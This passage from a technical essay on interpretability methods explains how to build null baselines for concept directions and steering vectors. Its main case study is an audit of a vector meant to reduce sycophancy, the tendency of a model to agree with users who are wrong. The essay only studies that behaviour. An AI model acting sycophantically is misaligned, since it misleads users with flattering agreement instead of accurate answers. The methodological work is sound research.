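Most pairs closely follow the chance distribution, and only the tail exceeds it. On ordinary text, the activations of the 2,066 most aligned pairs had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs, so the model probably uses these connections to some extent. But a group of neurons that all read and write along the same few directions could also produce a long tail, without any special link between particular pairs. Wang notes that comparing against uniformly random directions yields too many connections when the real vectors favour some directions, and the map has no baseline that matches the covariance of activations.

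So many pairs of attention heads beat the random-rotation baseline that it can't pick out a small set. On average across the three ways one head's output can enter another (through its queries, keys or values), 47% of GPT-2 small's head pairs were at least two standard deviations above chance. Many others were at least that far below chance, meaning they were closer to perpendicular than randomly oriented pairs would be. In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs were this far from chance in either direction. So the baseline mostly distinguishes trained weights from untrained ones.

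To select individual connections, Wang instead compared each pair with other pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, using the median and a robust estimate of the spread. This reduced 28,512 candidate connections to 1,051. Researchers can do the same for a concept direction by comparing a head's gain for "afraid" with the gains of other heads in its layer and with the same head's gains for the other 170 emotion vectors. A head with a gain of 1.8 for "afraid" and about 1.7 for most other emotions reads emotion vectors in general, or something else they share, rather than fear specifically.

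## Choosing baseline directions

A null family is a rule for generating baseline directions that keeps some properties of the tested direction and destroys the rest. If the tested direction outperforms its baselines, the reason must be among the destroyed properties. For example, baselines built from the same stories as the "afraid" direction share the vocabulary of those stories, so vocabulary alone can't explain why "afraid" outperforms them. A vector of random numbers shares almost nothing with "afraid", so "afraid" could outperform it for many reasons unrelated to fear.

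### Seven null families

In the table, N(0, M) is the normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix M. I is the identity matrix, so N(0, I) draws each coordinate independently with variance 1. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the columns of U_k are the activations' top k principal components, and δ_i is the difference within pair i. Researchers scale every draw to the length of the tested direction.

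| Null family | How to draw one | Keeps | Destroys | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | z from N(0, I) | Length | Everything about the model and the texts | This direction does more than an arbitrary one |
| Activation covariance | z from N(0, Σ) | How much activations vary along each axis | Any link to the concept | It does more than ordinary variation between texts |
| Top principal components | U_k a, with a from N(0, I_k) | The k main axes of variation | The direction's position among those axes | Lying among the main axes doesn't explain the effect |
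| Label-shuffled | Same recipe after randomly reassigning the labels | Texts, recipe and activations | Every systematic difference between the groups | The labels match something in the activations |
| Sign-flipped | (1/n) Σ ε_i δ_i, with each ε_i +1 or −1 at random | The above, and the pairing | Any consistent difference within pairs | The pairs differ in a consistent way |
| Other real concepts | Same recipe for another concept | Whatever concept vectors have in common | The particular concept | The effect belongs to this concept |
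| Untrained network | Same recipe on a network with random weights | Texts, labels and architecture | What the model learned | The result depends on training |

You can sample a direction from the activation covariance without computing the covariance matrix Σ. For each text i, you draw a standard normal number g_i, then sum g_i(x_i − m) over all texts, where x_i is the text's activation and m is the mean activation. Single-token activations vary along different axes than averages over whole stories, so the matching baseline for a vector computed from story averages also uses story averages.

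Baselines from this family can be nearly redundant if one component dominates the variance. In the two small Qwen models that Khan and colleagues studied, a single component accounted for over 99% of the variance in neutral text at some layers. Most draws there would point almost exactly along that component or directly opposite to it, so 100 baselines would effectively be one. Applying the same clean-up to the baselines as to the concept vector fixes this.

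The principal-component family gives its k axes equal weight. Luo and colleagues used the top eight components in their steering audit. When k is small, the baselines often resemble the tested direction. As k approaches the full number of dimensions, the family becomes isotropic.

### How a meaningless direction outperforms random ones

If activations are pure noise with variance 1 along each of 4,096 dimensions, and somebody randomly labels 100 texts "afraid" and 100 "calm", the means of the two groups will still lie about 9 standard deviations apart along the direction between them.

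1. Each class mean averages 100 texts, so it has variance 1/100 along each axis. The difference between the two means has variance 2/100.
2. The squared length of the difference is the sum over all axes, about 4,096 × 0.02 = 81.9. Its length is therefore about 9.05.
3. Along the difference itself, the two class means are 9.05 apart. Individual texts still scatter around their class mean with a standard deviation of about 1.

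A cut-off halfway between the groups therefore classifies every text correctly. New texts didn't contribute to the direction, so their expected separation is zero.

An isotropic baseline wouldn't reveal the problem. The gap between the groups along a random direction behaves like a single coordinate of the difference and has a standard deviation of √0.02, or about 0.14. The gap along the meaningless direction is about 9, which is 64 times that standard deviation, and no practical number of random draws would produce a gap close to it. A label-shuffled baseline would reveal the problem, because every reshuffling also produces a gap of about 9.

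If the activations vary equally along only 50 dimensions, the squared length in step 2 is 50 × 0.02 = 1, so randomly labelled groups are about 1 standard deviation apart. A cut-off halfway between them classifies 69% of the texts correctly. The largest gap among 1,000 isotropic directions would be about 0.46 standard deviations, so the meaningless direction still has a larger gap than any of them. If the variances are unequal, the participation ratio replaces the number of dimensions in this calculation.

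The next table adds a real concept that separates the groups by 2 standard deviations along its true direction. Where the expected gap is zero, the table gives the typical size of the gap that arises by chance.

| Direction | Texts used for testing | Gap in 4,096 dimensions | Gap in 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic, random labels | Any | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Difference in means, random labels | The 200 used to build it | 9.05 | 1.00 |
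| Difference in means, random labels | 200 new ones | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Difference in means, real concept | The 200 used to build it | 9.27 | 2.24 |
| Difference in means, real concept | 200 new ones | 0.43 | 1.79 |

In 4,096 dimensions of equal variance, a real concept is hard to distinguish from labels assigned by coin toss if both are tested on the texts used to build their directions. On new texts, the real concept's gap is 0.43, three times the typical chance gap. Its direction is still poor because the noise component is much longer than the signal component. More texts would improve it.

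### Shuffling the right units

For paired texts, randomly flipping the signs of the paired differences is better than reassigning labels freely. Suppose a pair's topic shifts both of its activations equally, with variance 9 along some axis, and each text adds its own variation with variance 1. The topic cancels within the pair, so the paired difference has variance 2. Free reassignment compares texts on different topics, whose difference has variance 20. The resulting directions would then mostly represent topic, which the tested direction doesn't, so the comparison would be unfair.

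Sign flipping assumes that if the concept made no difference, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one. Luo and colleagues call this assumption exchangeability. It fails if, for instance, the frightening version always came second in the prompt. Sign-flipped directions can also remain quite similar to the tested direction. This problem, called alignment leakage, particularly affects steering tests.

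Anthropic's emotion stories cover the same topics for every emotion, though they aren't paired. To compare "afraid" with "calm", we can pool the 12 stories from each emotion for each topic and randomly label 12 of the 24 "afraid". This keeps the topics balanced in every shuffle. The 2026 paper *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses the same idea for a different confound. It trains probes to predict which hidden states let a model recover the right answer. States at some positions in the text succeed more often than others, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The baseline therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers of interest beat this baseline, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5 7B.

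Labels should also be shuffled by whole text rather than by token. With 100 stories of 200 tokens per class, each class has 20,000 activations but only 100 independent stories. Shuffling individual tokens spreads each story over both groups, so the peculiarities of the stories cancel and the chance gap comes out too small. If all tokens of a story had the same activation, it would be √200, or about 14, times too small. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reassigns the labels of whole sequences when it trains its control probes, and their accuracy stayed at the level that a token's position alone would give.

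Averages over many shuffles can mislead. Each pattern of sign flips is as likely as its reverse, so the shuffled directions average to zero. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports average steering effects close to zero for shuffled and random vectors, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors. Shuffling should give an average near zero, so the informative figure is how often a single shuffled vector matches the real one.

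Shuffling the labels removes every systematic difference between the groups, including confounds. If all the frightening stories take place at night, shuffled directions represent neither fear nor night, so a direction that represents only night will outperform them on new stories with the same confound. Passing this test therefore shows that the labels match something in the activations, but other evidence is needed to show that it is fear.

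### TCAV and random example sets

Testing concept vectors against meaningless ones goes back to image classifiers. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a classifier's recognition of zebras, they

1. collected images of striped things and a set of random images,
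2. trained a linear classifier on the network's activations to separate the two sets, and took the vector perpendicular to its boundary as the concept vector,
3. computed, for every zebra image, whether a small step along this vector raises the network's score for "zebra", and
4. reported the fraction of zebra images for which it does.

A score near 1 means that moving towards "striped" almost always raises the network's output for "zebra". A meaningless vector should score about 0.5 on average.

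Kim and colleagues pointed out that a random set of images also produces a vector. They therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random images as the contrast each time. They kept a concept only if a t-test showed that its average score differed from 0.5. The test removed, for example, a "dotted" vector that had scored high for zebras at one layer.

Their test is weaker than it looks, because all 500 runs use the same concept images. Suppose somebody picks 30 unrelated images and calls them a concept. If the scores average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 between runs, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.0045, so the average is more than four standard errors from 0.5 even though the concept means nothing. More runs make the result look more certain, but they only measure how stable the vector is when the contrast images change, and a meaningless set of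 concept images can give a stable vector.

Later versions of the test compare the concept vector with vectors built to have no meaning. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) trains vectors to separate one random set from another and tests whether their average score differs from that of the concept vectors. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) shuffles the labels of the concept and contrast images, typically 500 times, and computes a p-value from the resulting scores. It found that vectors from shuffled labels don't follow a normal distribution and that the t-test underestimates how much they vary. For "afraid", recomputing the vector with new neutral texts would correspond to the original test, while shuffling the labels would correspond to the label-shuffling test and is the only one of the two that provides a baseline for a vector with no concept behind it.

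### Control tasks

Probes raise a related problem, because a flexible enough classifier can learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this for part-of-speech tagging, using activations from ELMo, an early language model. They randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so that "dog", for example, might be tagged as a verb everywhere it appeared. A probe can do this control task only by recognizing the word and memorizing its tag. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

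| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the network's accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo because the network does nearly as well on random tags. The comparison can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize from the first layer, which helps with both tasks.

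Shuffled labels follow no rule, so a probe trained on them falls to chance accuracy on new texts. Control tasks use labels that follow an arbitrary rule, which the probe can apply to new sentences that contain familiar words. For a similar test with the emotion stories, one could flip a coin for each of the 100 topics and label all stories on that topic "afraid" or "calm" accordingly. If the resulting direction separates new stories on the same topics, then recognizing topics is enough to pass a test on familiar topics, and a proper test needs stories on new ones.

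*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't work like real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so a pure memorizer is the best possible model. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags reflects only the probe. It found substantially lower control task accuracy on an untrained model, so accuracy also depends on how well the activations preserve word identity. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too flexible or that the model represents individual words very clearly. Testing an untrained network can help distinguish these explanations.

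### Untrained networks

The randomly initialized copies of BERT in the opening section detected sentiment about as well as the trained model, probably because even an untrained network preserves information about which words a text contains.

Other interpretability methods have also produced convincing results on random networks. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's decision. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) cites a 2018 study in which many aspects of these maps stayed the same after the researchers randomized the network and the labels in its dataset. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists similar results for probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits. According to that paper, some false findings come from testing many hypotheses at once, and a standard statistical correction removes them. Others are effects that are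 large compared with chance but no larger than those the same method finds in a random network, and detecting them requires a comparison with that network.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used a language model to write an explanation of what each learned direction responds to, then tested how well the explanation picked out the tokens that activate it. They repeated this on four altered versions of each model:

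- every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance,
- the same, but with the trained token embeddings kept,
- the model's actual weights before training began,
- the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of each token's embedding.

The last version removes any consistent information about words, and its explanations scored near chance. Directions from the other three often scored about as well as those from the trained model, although the gap was larger for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues could distinguish the trained models from the random networks by measuring how widely each direction's activation spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread grew with depth, which suggests that deeper layers have more abstract features. Most directions in the random networks kept responding to one or a few tokens.

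For "afraid", keeping the trained embeddings makes the baseline harder to beat, because embeddings alone separate pleasant from unpleasant emotions, as Hollowell's experiment showed. The fully random network shows how much of a result comes from the texts and the architecture. The version with trained embeddings also includes what the model learned about single words.

*SAEBench* (2025) found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Ordinary probes reached 94% accuracy on a trained Pythia model and 84% on a randomly initialized one, and sparse autoencoders from the trained model did significantly better on most measures that use labelled concepts. Training therefore added 10 points to probe accuracy. Comparing the trained model's 94% with the 50% expected from guessing between two equally common classes would overstate that gain as 44 points.

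Untrained networks can serve as baselines only for reading concepts from activations, not for steering. Their output is gibberish, so steering them can't change any meaningful behaviour. The cosine between a trained network's "afraid" vector and an untrained network's is meaningless, as it is for any two models, so the fair comparison is how accurately each vector separates new texts in its own network.

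### Searching among random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B and an autoencoder with 73,728 directions. In one baseline, these directions stay fixed at their random starting values throughout training. In a "soft-frozen" baseline, they can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those starting values.

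The soft-frozen version nearly matched full training. Its explanations scored 0.88, compared with 0.90. It explained 79% of the variance in activations, compared with 85%, and did at least as well at changing one fact about a city while preserving others. But its directions aren't really random, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, that is 29 standard deviations above chance.

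The fully random directions are better evidence. They explained only 58% of the variance and did worse at editing facts (0.57–0.62, compared with 0.72–0.74). But when a probe could use only the single best direction for a concept, they and the trained autoencoder both scored 0.70 at one setting.

Choosing the best of 73,728 directions helps to explain this match. If the activations use about 50 effective dimensions, the correlation between readings along a random direction and readings along a given concept direction has a standard deviation of 1/√50, or 0.14. The best of 73,728 random directions would then reach a correlation of about 0.55. The baseline for a direction found by a search therefore needs the same search. If someone picks the best of 32 layers for "afraid", each shuffled direction should also get its best of 32 layers.

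Korznikov and colleagues drew some of their initial directions isotropically. They drew others from a normal distribution with the covariance of activations on 100,000 tokens of web text, then scaled them to length 1. This second method works equally well for baselines for a single concept direction.

### Vectors for other real concepts

None of the random families contain another meaningful direction, so outperforming them doesn't show that an effect is specific to fear. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) proposes a competing-target test for specificity. The test uses the same method to build vectors for two rival targets, then scores both vectors on each target. A vector's specificity is its score on its own target minus the rival vector's score on that target.

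The rival's vector matters because instructions to follow any ethical framework might make a model more careful or explicit in general, and vectors built from such instructions would have the same effect. Suppose vector A raises the score for framework A by 0.20, vector B raises it by 0.19, and a random vector raises it by 0.02. A's advantage is 0.18 over the random vector but only 0.01 over B, so nearly all of A's effect is generic. Subtracting the random vector's effect can't remove the generic part, because a random vector doesn't have it. The paper found that its vectors were interchangeable, as its title states.

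The set of 171 emotion vectors offers many baselines for "afraid", but they test different things. Outperforming "bored" could show only that unpleasant, high-arousal emotions differ from dull ones. Outperforming "angry" is better evidence of something specific to fear, because anger is also unpleasant and high-arousal. "Terrified" is a poor baseline because even a perfect fear vector should behave much like it, so failing to outperform it would not count against "afraid". Researchers should choose the baselines before seeing the results, since some of the 170 other vectors will make any vector look specific.

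### Two controls in one study

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, used random and label-shuffled directions as baselines. The study has 636 short sentences with "energy" scores from −5 (despair and self-blame) to +5 (compassion and peace). Zhao extracted vectors for the sentences from four sentence-embedding models, which turn each sentence into one vector, and from layer 24 of Qwen2.5 3B. Zhao then used ridge regression (linear regression with a penalty on large weights) to find a direction that predicts the score.

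The first control compares how much of the variance between sentences lies along the learned direction and along random directions. The learned direction accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance, depending on the model. Averages over 500 random directions ranged from 0.049% to 0.259%. In all five models, the learned direction accounted for more variance than any random direction.

This control is nearly uninformative because an isotropic random direction in d dimensions holds 1/d of the variance on average, whatever the data. The two extremes match the values expected for the models with 2,048 and 384 dimensions, which are 1/2,048 (0.049%) and 1/384 (0.26%), so Zhao could have predicted them without any activations. Random directions that follow the covariance of the activations hold a share of about 1 divided by the participation ratio. Participation ratios of 21 and 61, which are ordinary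 for transformers, would be enough for these random directions to match the learned ones.

In the second control, Zhao removed a direction from all the sentence vectors and trained a new probe on what remained of the vectors. The table gives R², the share of the variation in held-out sentences' scores that the probe predicts.

| Model | Nothing removed | Learned direction removed | Shuffled-score direction removed |
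|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-large | 0.791 | 0.499 | 0.789 |
| MPNet | 0.743 | 0.400 | 0.740 |
| MiniLM | 0.634 | 0.262 | 0.632 |
| Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 0.758 | 0.439 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, layer 24 | 0.781 | 0.273 | 0.776 |

The shuffled-score control is more informative. It uses the same sentences and the same regression as the learned direction, and changes only which score is matched with which sentence. The drop in R² therefore can't be a general effect of removing a direction that ridge regression produces. Zhao also reports that shuffled-score directions account for substantially less variance than the learned direction, which is better evidence of the learned direction's prominence than the comparison with 1/d.

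Even this control is fairly easy to pass, because removing one irrelevant direction out of hundreds hardly affects a new probe. The drop may also be exaggerated, because Zhao seems to fit the learned direction on all 636 sentences, including those later used for testing. Removing a direction that fits the test scores can leave conflicting patterns in the training and test data, which lowers R² further. Fitting the direction on the training sentences alone would avoid this.

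Neither control tests whether the direction represents a state of mind or something simpler. Word and word-pair counts alone gave an R² of 0.444, more than half the best models' R², whereas probes trained on shuffled scores stayed near chance. The scores also run from unpleasant to pleasant, so the direction could mostly represent sentiment. Zhao could test this by using another real concept as a baseline. This would involve extracting a sentiment direction from film reviews, removing it from the sentence vectors, and checking whether R² falls as much as it does when the learned direction is removed.

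## Testing steering and ablation against baselines

Suppose steering with an "afraid" direction changes a model's answers more than steering with any of 100 random directions. The comparison is fair only if all 101 vectors disturb the model equally, and giving them equal length doesn't guarantee that. Later layers may amplify one vector and mostly dampen another of the same length. The "afraid" vector could then have the largest effect just because the model is more sensitive to that direction, regardless of what the direction represents.

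### Matching the dose

Off-target KL measures the disturbance at the output. Researchers run the model on prompts unrelated to the concept, once with the intervention and once without, and compare the next-token probabilities:

KL = Σ_t p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

Here p(t) is the probability of token t without the intervention and q(t) is the probability with it. The KL averaged over prompts is zero if the intervention doesn't change these probabilities. If a model gives two tokens 50% each and the intervention changes this to 71% and 29%, the KL is about 0.1.

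For small interventions, a formula given by Luo and colleagues in *SteerCheck* shows why length and KL can disagree. Let v be the direction, c its coefficient, κ the off-target KL, and g the gradient of the behaviour score s with respect to the activation. Then

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv and Δs ≈ c v·g

F is the Fisher information matrix, and vᵀFv measures how strongly the next-token probabilities respond to a small push along v. Solving the left equation for c and substituting it into the right one gives

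Δs ≈ √(2κ) · v·g / √(vᵀFv)

At a fixed κ, only the alignment with the behaviour and the sensitivity of the output matter, and the length of v cancels.

Suppose two directions have length 1. The first has vᵀFv = 4 and v·g = 2, and the second has vᵀFv = 0.25 and v·g = 1. With c = 0.2 for both, the behaviour changes by 0.4 for the first and 0.2 for the second, so the first looks twice as strong. But the first has a KL of 0.08 and the second has a KL of 0.005. Raising the second direction's coefficient to 0.8 brings its KL up to 0.08, and it then changes the behaviour by 0.8, twice as much as the first.

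Matching KL also has weaknesses. The formula fails for large interventions, so researchers must run the model to search for each coefficient. The result also depends on the unrelated prompts and on how many tokens the average covers. If the model is insensitive to a direction, reaching the target KL may require such a long vector that the activation ends up far from anything the model normally produces.

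Length is even less reliable across models. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) steered Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters towards concepts such as Paris. The length of the raw difference-in-means vector ranged from 12% to 27% of the residual vector's length, with no clear relation to model size. When they used the raw vector with a fixed coefficient, the effect grew steadily with model size, as if steerability emerged in larger models. When they instead set the length as a fraction of the residual vector's length and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts, the effect rose by 0.31 per doubling of model size, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.73, which includes zero.

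They conclude that correcting any one of their measurement choices removes the trend, which is a little strong. When only the outcome measure was improved, and the vectors were still raw and the layer still fixed, the slope was 0.22 with an interval from −0.02 to 0.62, which barely includes zero. The evidence supports "no detectable trend" but does not rule out a moderate one.

Wu and colleagues also found that the effect of steering rises with strength, peaks, and then falls as the output degrades. The ranking of two directions that peak at different strengths can therefore depend on the strength used to compare them.

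The steering vector's length relative to the residual vector is still a usable rough measure of steering strength. *How Far Can You Steer?* tested four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found a rank correlation of 0.82 between this relative length and how much steering worsened next-token prediction on Wikipedia text. However, Wu and colleagues warn that matching relative length doesn't guarantee an equal effect on the model's function.

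### One vector against 960 baselines

*SteerCheck* tests a single steering vector against matched baselines. Luo and colleagues built a vector to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, by averaging the differences between paired activations at layer 28 of Qwen3 14B. Adding the vector at every token after the prompt raised the logit difference between two answers by 4.23, averaged over 128 questions.

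They compared the concept direction with 320 isotropic directions, 320 directions in the space of the top eight principal components, and 320 sign-flipped directions. For each direction, they searched for the coefficient that gave an off-target KL between 0.09 and 0.11 over 16 tokens. The search used only neutral prompts, so nobody could tune a coefficient to improve the result.

Luo and colleagues fixed the pass criteria in advance. The vector had to beat every family at p < 0.01, corrected for three comparisons, on both the mean effect and the seventh-smallest of the 128 individual effects. The second statistic shows whether steering backfires on some questions.

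| Baseline family | 95th percentile of mean effect | Draws above the vector's 4.23 | Corrected p | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 0% |
| Top principal components | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.009 | 8% |
| Sign-flipped | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.016 | 25% |

The vector's mean effect beat the isotropic and principal-component baselines but narrowly failed against the sign-flipped ones. It would have passed that last test at the more common threshold of 0.05.

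On the other statistic, the vector failed against all three families, with p-values between 0.79 and 0.97. The seventh-smallest effect was −1.5, so steering moved the score in the wrong direction by at least 1.5 on at least seven questions. Luo and colleagues did not establish how often this part of the test would detect a good vector, so they treat the result as a failure to show the effect, not as evidence that it is absent.

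The isotropic directions also raised the score, by 1.12 on average, or 26.5% of the concept vector's effect. Under the formula above, v and −v have opposite effects, so random directions should average zero. Apparently, a disturbance of this size raises the score somewhat whatever its direction. A comparison with the unsteered model would attribute this increase to the concept vector as well.

After the test, Luo and colleagues grouped the 960 baselines by their cosine with the concept vector.

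| Average cosine with the concept vector | Mean effect | Share of the concept vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | 2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |
| 1 (the vector itself) | 4.23 | 100% |

The concept clearly matters, because directions that point away from the vector lower the score, and the opposite of the vector gives −3.90. But a direction with a cosine of 0.30 with the vector has only 9% of its squared length along it and still produces 73% of the effect. Beating isotropic directions therefore shows that the vector works better than directions with a cosine near zero, but not that it is the model's direction for the behaviour, since many other directions do nearly as well.

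The table mixes three families, so part of the effect at 0.30 may come from what else those directions contain. Luo and colleagues avoid this in another experiment in the same paper, where they constructed directions with a known cosine to the behaviour gradient g and matched their KL. The effect was 1.70 at a cosine of 0.02, 3.42 at 0.10, and 4.27 at 0.20. Raising the cosine tenfold increased the effect only 2.5 times, whereas the small-intervention formula predicts close to a tenfold increase. So the curve flattens because the effect saturates at this dose. The concept vector has a cosine of just 0.15 with the gradient.

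Good directions are hard to compare at a saturated dose. At a lower dose, the difference between a cosine of 0.5 and one of 0.9 should be larger relative to the total effect, but the effect would also be smaller relative to noise.

### Why sign-flipped directions still point at the concept

Flipping the signs of half the pairs at random does not reliably remove the concept. The cosines of the 320 sign-flipped directions with the concept vector had a standard deviation of 0.577, the same as if each cosine were picked uniformly between −1 and 1, compared with 0.014 for isotropic directions.

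Let u be the unit vector along the mean of the paired differences δ_i, and let p_i = δ_i·u. A sign-flipped baseline is (1/n) Σ ε_i δ_i, where each ε_i is a random sign.

1. The baseline's component along u is (1/n) Σ ε_i p_i. It averages zero, and its standard deviation is rms(p)/√n, where rms is the root mean square.
2. The baseline's squared length is (1/n²) times the sum of all products ε_i ε_j δ_i·δ_j. The products of different pairs average zero, which leaves (1/n²) Σ |δ_i|². The length is therefore about rms(|δ|)/√n.
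3. The cosine is the component divided by the length, and √n cancels. Its standard deviation is about

A = rms(p) / rms(|δ|)

A² is the share of the pairs' total squared length that lies along the mean direction. Because n has dropped out, collecting more pairs doesn't reduce the leakage.

Suppose each of 100 differences is 0.6 along the concept direction u plus 0.8 in its own random perpendicular direction. Their mean has a length of about 0.6 and points almost exactly along u. If the baseline gives each difference a random sign before averaging, the numbers of pluses and minuses typically differ by about 10, so the component along u is about 0.06 in size. The perpendicular parts average to about 0.08. The baseline is only about 0.1 long, a sixth of the real vector's length, but its cosine with u is about 0.6 or −0.6. Scaled to the real vector's length, it pushes substantially towards the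 concept in half of the draws and away from it in the other half.

Leakage grows with the quality of the pairs. If every pair differed in exactly the same way, A would be 1 and every sign-flipped direction would be the concept vector or its opposite. In Braun's experiments, the datasets that were easiest to steer had an average cosine of about 0.5 between the differences and their mean. If the differences have similar lengths, A is at least as large as that average, so these datasets would also have baselines that are hard to beat.

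For the tested vector, A was 0.61, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues also simulated sign flips for 21 combinations of layer and text set in two related families of Qwen models. The standard deviation of the cosines ranged from 0.44 to 0.92, and A predicted it with a correlation of 0.98 and an average error of 0.075.

The sign-flip test measures how often randomly assigned signs produce a vector that works as well as the real one. If the sign within each pair is arbitrary under the null hypothesis, 4 out of 320 is a valid p-value despite the leakage. But all four of those directions had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with the concept vector. They are nearly the same vector, so the fact that they work as well is little evidence against it. The test is therefore weak at telling a specific direction from a non-specific one, and a narrow failure like this one means little without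 the distribution of cosines.

Throwing out the aligned draws would invalidate the p-value, which relies on the tested vector being one of the possible draws. The tested vector has a cosine of 1 with itself, so the same rule would throw it out too. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting A and the cosines instead, which can be computed from the stored activations without running the model again.

### Positive controls and a reversed user

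To check that a vector could pass their test, Luo and colleagues also tried concepts that should be easy. They built one vector for switching from English to French and another for less toxic language, then tested each in Qwen3 14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 512 questions and 999 baselines per family. The French vector passed the complete test in both models, including the part about the worst-affected questions. The detoxifying vector passed only in DeepSeek.

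These runs used a different form of sign flipping, with exactly eight pluses and eight minuses in every block of 16 pairs. In the example with 100 pairs, balancing the signs would remove the leakage entirely, because the p_i are all equal and cancel. In real data the p_i vary, so some leakage remains. The all-plus pattern that produces the real vector isn't balanced, so the real vector can no longer be one of the draws, and the usual justification for the p-value holds only approximately.

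The three passes are also fragile, since none survived a sensitivity analysis with Γ = 1.10. Under the usual definition, that value allows the odds of a plus sign to be as high as 1.1 to 1, or about 52% to 48%.

The signs may not be arbitrary in the sycophancy data, because in the texts used to build the sycophancy vector, the positive answer always begins with "No" and the negative one with "Yes". The vector may partly represent saying "No", and sign flipping can't detect this or other confounds.

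Luo and colleagues took 64 facts and wrote two prompts for each, one in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right. A truthfulness vector should improve performance when the user is wrong without hurting it when the user is right. A vector for contradicting people should also help when the user is wrong, but it should hurt performance when the user is right. They scored two models in two ways, and all four combinations improved when the user was wrong, which is the result most papers would report. In three of the four, performance fell by more than the allowed margin when the user was right.

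Three human raters then judged freely written answers about the same facts. Steering raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and by 3 when the user was right. For Qwen, the changes were 2 points and 0. Steering therefore clearly improved the written answers only for DeepSeek, even though Qwen had the better scores and DeepSeek had looked merely contrary.

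Luo and colleagues list further limits. They computed the cosines after seeing the verdict, and the relation between cosine and effect comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model. On new questions from a fact-checking dataset, the vector's effect on the score carried over in Qwen but not in DeepSeek or Google's Gemma 3 27B, and accuracy didn't improve reliably in any of the three.

### A study in which baselines averaged zero

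*How Far Can You Steer?* reaches a more favourable conclusion with the same kind of vector. It steers towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. For each case, it uses the strongest steering that keeps the estimated loss on three general benchmarks within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Across the resulting 109 settings, steering raised the probability of the intended answer on new questions by an average of 0.124 (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144).

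Each setting has three kinds of baseline, with 20 of each. To match KL, the study used 48 prompts about the other behaviours and accepted a coefficient if its KL was within 10% of the target. This succeeded for 94.7% of the draws. The figures below pool the results for the four models.

| Baseline | Mean gain | Settings in which the concept vector exceeded the baselines' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
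| Random, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| Random, same off-target KL | 0.003 | 84% |
| Sign-flipped, same length | 0.001 | 72% |

Sign-flipped directions average near zero by construction, so the last column is more informative. It fits the *SteerCheck* results quite well. Random directions were harder to beat when matched on KL than when matched on length, as expected if concept vectors lie along directions to which the output is sensitive. Sign-flipped directions were even harder to beat, and in Llama 3.1 8B the concept vector exceeded their 97.5th percentile in only 53% of settings. If their cosines are spread as evenly as in *SteerCheck*, two of every 20 would have a cosine above 0.8, which is enough to explain many of the failures.

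The two studies still differ in their isotropic baselines, which averaged 26.5% of the concept vector's effect in one and about 1% in the other. Several design choices could explain this difference.

- *How Far Can You Steer?* steers in both directions and counts movement in the intended one as a gain. If any disturbance pushes answers the same way, this counts as a gain in one case and a loss in the other, and the two cancel. *SteerCheck* reports an average for one direction only.
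- Its score follows the meaning of an answer whichever letter carries it, so a general preference for one letter also cancels. The sycophancy vector comes from texts with fixed "Yes" and "No" answers.
- It caps the strength by the damage to benchmarks, while *SteerCheck* uses one fixed KL at which effects were already saturating. At low doses, effects are closer to linear and random directions should average zero.
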